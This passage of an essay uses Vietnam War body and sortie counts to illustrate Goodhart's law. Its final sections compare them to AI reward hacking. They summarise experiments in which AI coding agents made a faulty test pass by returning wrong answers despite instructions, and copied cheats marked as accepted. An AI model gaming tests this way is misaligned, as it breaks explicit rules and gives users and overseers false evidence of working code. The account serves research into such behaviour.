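Westmoreland planned to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, could replace them, so his staff needed a count of the dead to track progress. According to *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a dissertation on how the Army measured its progress, the 1966 rule for a confirmed kill required that someone had counted the body and that the dead person was either a male of fighting age or known to have carried arms. Read literally, the rule let a patrol count any dead man of fighting age, armed or not. Units were not supposed to report probable kills.

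The troops who fought usually counted the bodies themselves, and they rarely marked them to prevent double counting. Most fights were small. Daddis, using figures from Thomas Thayer's *War Without Fronts* (1985), notes that only 44 of more than 900 communist ground assaults in 1966 involved a battalion or more. The national total was therefore the sum of many small counts that outsiders could hardly check.

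Superiors then judged officers by the numbers the officers themselves had reported. In October 1966 McNamara visited one division and was visibly displeased that its body count was lower than another's. A field command lasted six to twelve months, too short to show much progress in winning over a village but long enough to report many dead. The 25th Infantry Division ran a contest called "Best of the Pack", in which a platoon earned 10 points for each "possible body count", 100 for a captured crew-served weapon and 200 for a tactical radio. It lost 500 points for each American killed, the same number it earned for 50 possible bodies.

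Some of the inflation in body counts started at headquarters. When a siege of the Special Forces camp at Pleiku lifted in late 1965, Westmoreland's chief of staff wanted a body count at once for a briefing. Major Charles Beckwith, who commanded the camp, refused to give one until his men had been outside the perimeter. By the time he reported 40 enemy casualties, headquarters in Saigon had already announced five times as many.

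Analysts in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office estimated that enemy deaths were 29 percent below the official count in 1966 and 34 percent below in 1967. They could not tell how much of the gap came from double-counting, false reports or dead civilians. But they did identify an incentive to inflate the count: "Padded claims kept everyone happy", while a low count led to questions about why so many Americans had died for so little.

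Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, thinks the totals at headquarters were off by no more than 15 or 20 percent, and that the serious distortion happened in the field. He argues that artillery and bombing caused the largest share of the counted deaths, and that assessments of those strikes were more cautious. That is hard to reconcile with the analysts' figures for 1966 and 1967. Daddis also describes an officer struggling to count the dead after an artillery strike scattered their remains over a wide area. Careful assessment seems unlikely in those conditions.

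Many of the Army's own generals distrusted the count. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. Jones's Army War College article *Post-War Truth Telling* reports that 64 percent replied and that 61 percent of those called body counts "often inflated", which is about 68 generals, or two-fifths of everyone Kinnard asked. They were giving opinions from memory, but they had sent or received these reports themselves. One wrote that many commanders "resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command (reprinted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*). Nobody has produced a comparable statement from a general about bomb loads.

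The most notorious figures came from Operation Speedy Express, which the 9th Infantry Division fought in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969. Askonas gives 10,899 enemy reported dead, 2,579 prisoners and 748 captured weapons, or nearly 15 reported dead for every weapon. About 270 Americans died, according to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*, so the division reported about 40 enemy dead for every American killed.

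The missing weapons don't prove that the dead were civilians, since survivors could have carried weapons away. But Wikipedia's *Operation Speedy Express* cites an internal Defense Department report that put civilian casualties at 5,000 to 7,000. If all of them died and were included in the body count, they made up 46 to 64 percent of it. The share was lower if some were only wounded. General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's successor, later gave the division's commander, Julian Ewell, a higher command.

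### False entries and hollow ones

A unit could raise its body count by inventing dead soldiers, or by killing civilians and calling them soldiers. A service could raise its sortie count without lying, because a half-loaded aircraft that took off, attacked a target and came home had flown one sortie, and the clerk who recorded it was right. Clodfelter mentions a Navy A-4 pilot who was sent to attack the Thanh Hoa bridge with no bombs and told to strafe it with his 20-millimetre cannon, which also counted as one attack sortie.

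To check a body count, an inspector had to reach the battlefield, or at least compare the number of dead with the number of captured weapons. Checking the sortie count against the flight logs would have turned up nothing wrong. To detect the light loads, an inspector also needed the tonnage, which the Air Force had. Dividing tons by sorties shows the drop in May. The light loads were hardly a secret, since McConnell was arguing about them with Sharp and McNamara at the time.

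The body count, like the sortie count, included entries with little military value. A general quoted by Kinnard shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on "a body-counting mission". A patrol sent out only to find bodies might report them honestly and still have risked lives just to raise the count, as an unnecessary sortie did.

### More flights from the same bombs

Suppose a command has B tons of bombs for the month and uses all of them. It flies S sorties with an average load of L tons, so S × L = B. If every ton does the same amount of damage, k, then total damage D is

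D = k × S × L = k × B

and the number of sorties has dropped out. Twice as many flights with half the load do the same damage, for about twice the expected loss of aircraft.

Damage is rarely proportional to the bomb load. Against scattered trucks, the second ton on an aircraft may add much less damage than the first. If damage per flight grows with the square root of the load, doubling the flights and halving the loads raises total damage by about 41 percent. A bridge may need several hits close together, so that small loads achieve very little. If damage per flight grows with the square of the load, the same change cuts the total in half. Whether light loads made sense therefore depended on the target and can't be judged from a table of sorties.

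### Goodhart's law and the four mechanisms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this, which can occur together.

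The regressional mechanism is the simplest. A proxy is the goal plus some noise, so anyone who picks the highest scores is partly picking noise. McNamara ran this risk when he used sortie rates to decide how many squadrons to send, because good weather or a short flight to the target could raise a squadron's rate. But noise can't explain why the average load fell by a third between April and May.

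The case partly fits the extremal mechanism, in which pushing a proxy to extreme values takes it out of the range where it tracked the goal. Another sortie meant another load of bombs on a target while bombs were plentiful, but once they ran short it meant spreading the same bombs more thinly. However, June's sortie count was hardly higher than March's. The supply of bombs had fallen, so there were no longer enough to fill a number of flights that had been reasonable in March.

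The causal mechanism fits best. In this mechanism, someone changes the proxy directly and bypasses whatever connected it to the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. The number of sorties had been a rough guide to damage because aircraft carried bombs. Sharp's staff broke that link when they fixed the number of sorties and let the bomb load vary. This could happen without any competition or bad faith.

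The adversarial mechanism requires people with their own aims who exploit a proxy that someone else relies on. Padded body counts fit this mechanism, and so would partial bomb loads if the rivalry story is true. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras to kill for the money. They call it a "supposed situation", and the rivalry story needs the same caution.

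*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect such behaviour from rivals, arguing that competitors will target any proxy used to rank them. In its computer model, agents compete on their scores relative to one another, and their own wish to do the job well limits how far they drift from the real goal. The argument makes a race over sorties more plausible, but it concerns competition in general and is not evidence about 1966.

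In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In their model, the outcome depends on the gap between proxy and goal. If the gap follows a normal distribution, only the weak form appears, but if enormous gaps are common enough, the very highest proxy scores go with worse results. The extra sorties of 1966 could fit either form. If bomb damage was proportional to tonnage, they added none, and they did harm once the extra aircraft losses are included.

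### Would counting tons have worked better?

A commander judged on tonnage would have had no reason to send out six aircraft with one bomb each, but he would have had other bad incentives. He could have dropped two tons on a target that needed half a ton, chosen nearby targets so that his aircraft could carry more bombs and less fuel, or used up unwanted bombs on empty jungle. Bombs that pilots jettisoned to escape enemy fighters might have counted as tons expended. McNamara's annoyance that the forces had left part of June's allotment unused suggests how easily consumption could have become a target.

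Operation Attleboro, a ground offensive north-west of Saigon in the autumn of 1966, produced impressive figures. Daddis reports more than 1,600 sorties, 12,000 tons of bombs and 1,016 casualties inflicted on a Viet Cong division, which comes to nearly 12 tons per casualty. The division withdrew towards its bases in Cambodia, but the Viet Cong returned after the American units left.

Tonnage was also a poor measure of success across the whole air war. By Clodfelter's figures, the United States dropped more than 8 million tons of bombs on Southeast Asia in nine years, and South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia all had communist governments less than two years after the last raid. He calculates that in August 1967 the communist forces in the South needed only 34 tons of supplies a day from outside. In 1966 the Air Force alone dropped an average of about 190 tons of bombs a day on the North, but even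 an accurate tonnage figure would not have shown whether those supplies were getting through.

Sorties and tons both measure effort. Crane (2012), reviewing *No Sure Victory* in the *Journal of American History*, describes a system of assessment that "mistook effort for progress", which fits the air war at least as well as the ground war. Using tons and sorties together would have been better than using either alone, because it would have exposed the light loads. But adding measures also has limits. Askonas counts more than 180 in use at Westmoreland's headquarters, where the staff had no clear strategy by which to judge which ones mattered most.

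### The case and AI systems

People who train AI systems have a similar problem, because a system can satisfy the objective they wrote down without serving its purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they often use human examples to think about it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) draws on case studies of metrics that failed in practice, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional mechanism with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. No known work on AI cites the bomb loads of 1966. Askonas applies Goodhart's law to the body count, but in an essay about military history.

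The nearest AI equivalent to a half-loaded sortie is probably a padded answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues imagine that longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run longer. An automated scorer might then learn to reward length, and a system trained to score well on it would write longer answers that were no better. The extra words would be real, as the extra flights were. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but expected that later ones might.

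AI models now cheat readily on tests in some conditions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, which were AI models working on programming problems with software tools. Each problem included one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

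When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's submissions. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. The cause was one sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed those tests. When Vaid gave lone agents that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and without the sentence. After an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

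Rejecting the cheats did not fully prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where Vaid planted one cheater and labelled nothing as accepted, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Most of these results come from one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

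The label "accepted" was accurate in the same limited sense as the sortie count, since the code had passed the visible tests and rerunning them would have confirmed it. Vaid recommends accepting code only if it also passes hidden tests. Tonnage could have provided a similar check in 1966. Agents cheated more once they knew from the acceptance sentence what would count, even though they had no rival to beat. That seems closer to Sharp's fixed sortie requirement than to a race between the Air Force and the Navy, which Vaid's experiments did not try to reproduce.

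The resemblance has limits. Unlike the agents, the services had careers and budgets to protect. The agents were also breaking an explicit rule, and returning a wrong answer to satisfy a faulty test did not help the user, whereas a light bomb load was sometimes sensible. In 1966 there were also superiors who could object and did. McConnell argued for full loads, and McNamara ordered sortie rates reduced.

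Causes are also much easier to establish in an experiment. Agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the record showed it as accepted, but Vaid puts more weight on the trials that changed only the label, because a model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause of its behaviour. Historians of the bomb shortage have a pilot's complaint and an intelligence officer's recollection, and they cannot test what the Air Force would have done in May 1966 without the Navy as a rival.
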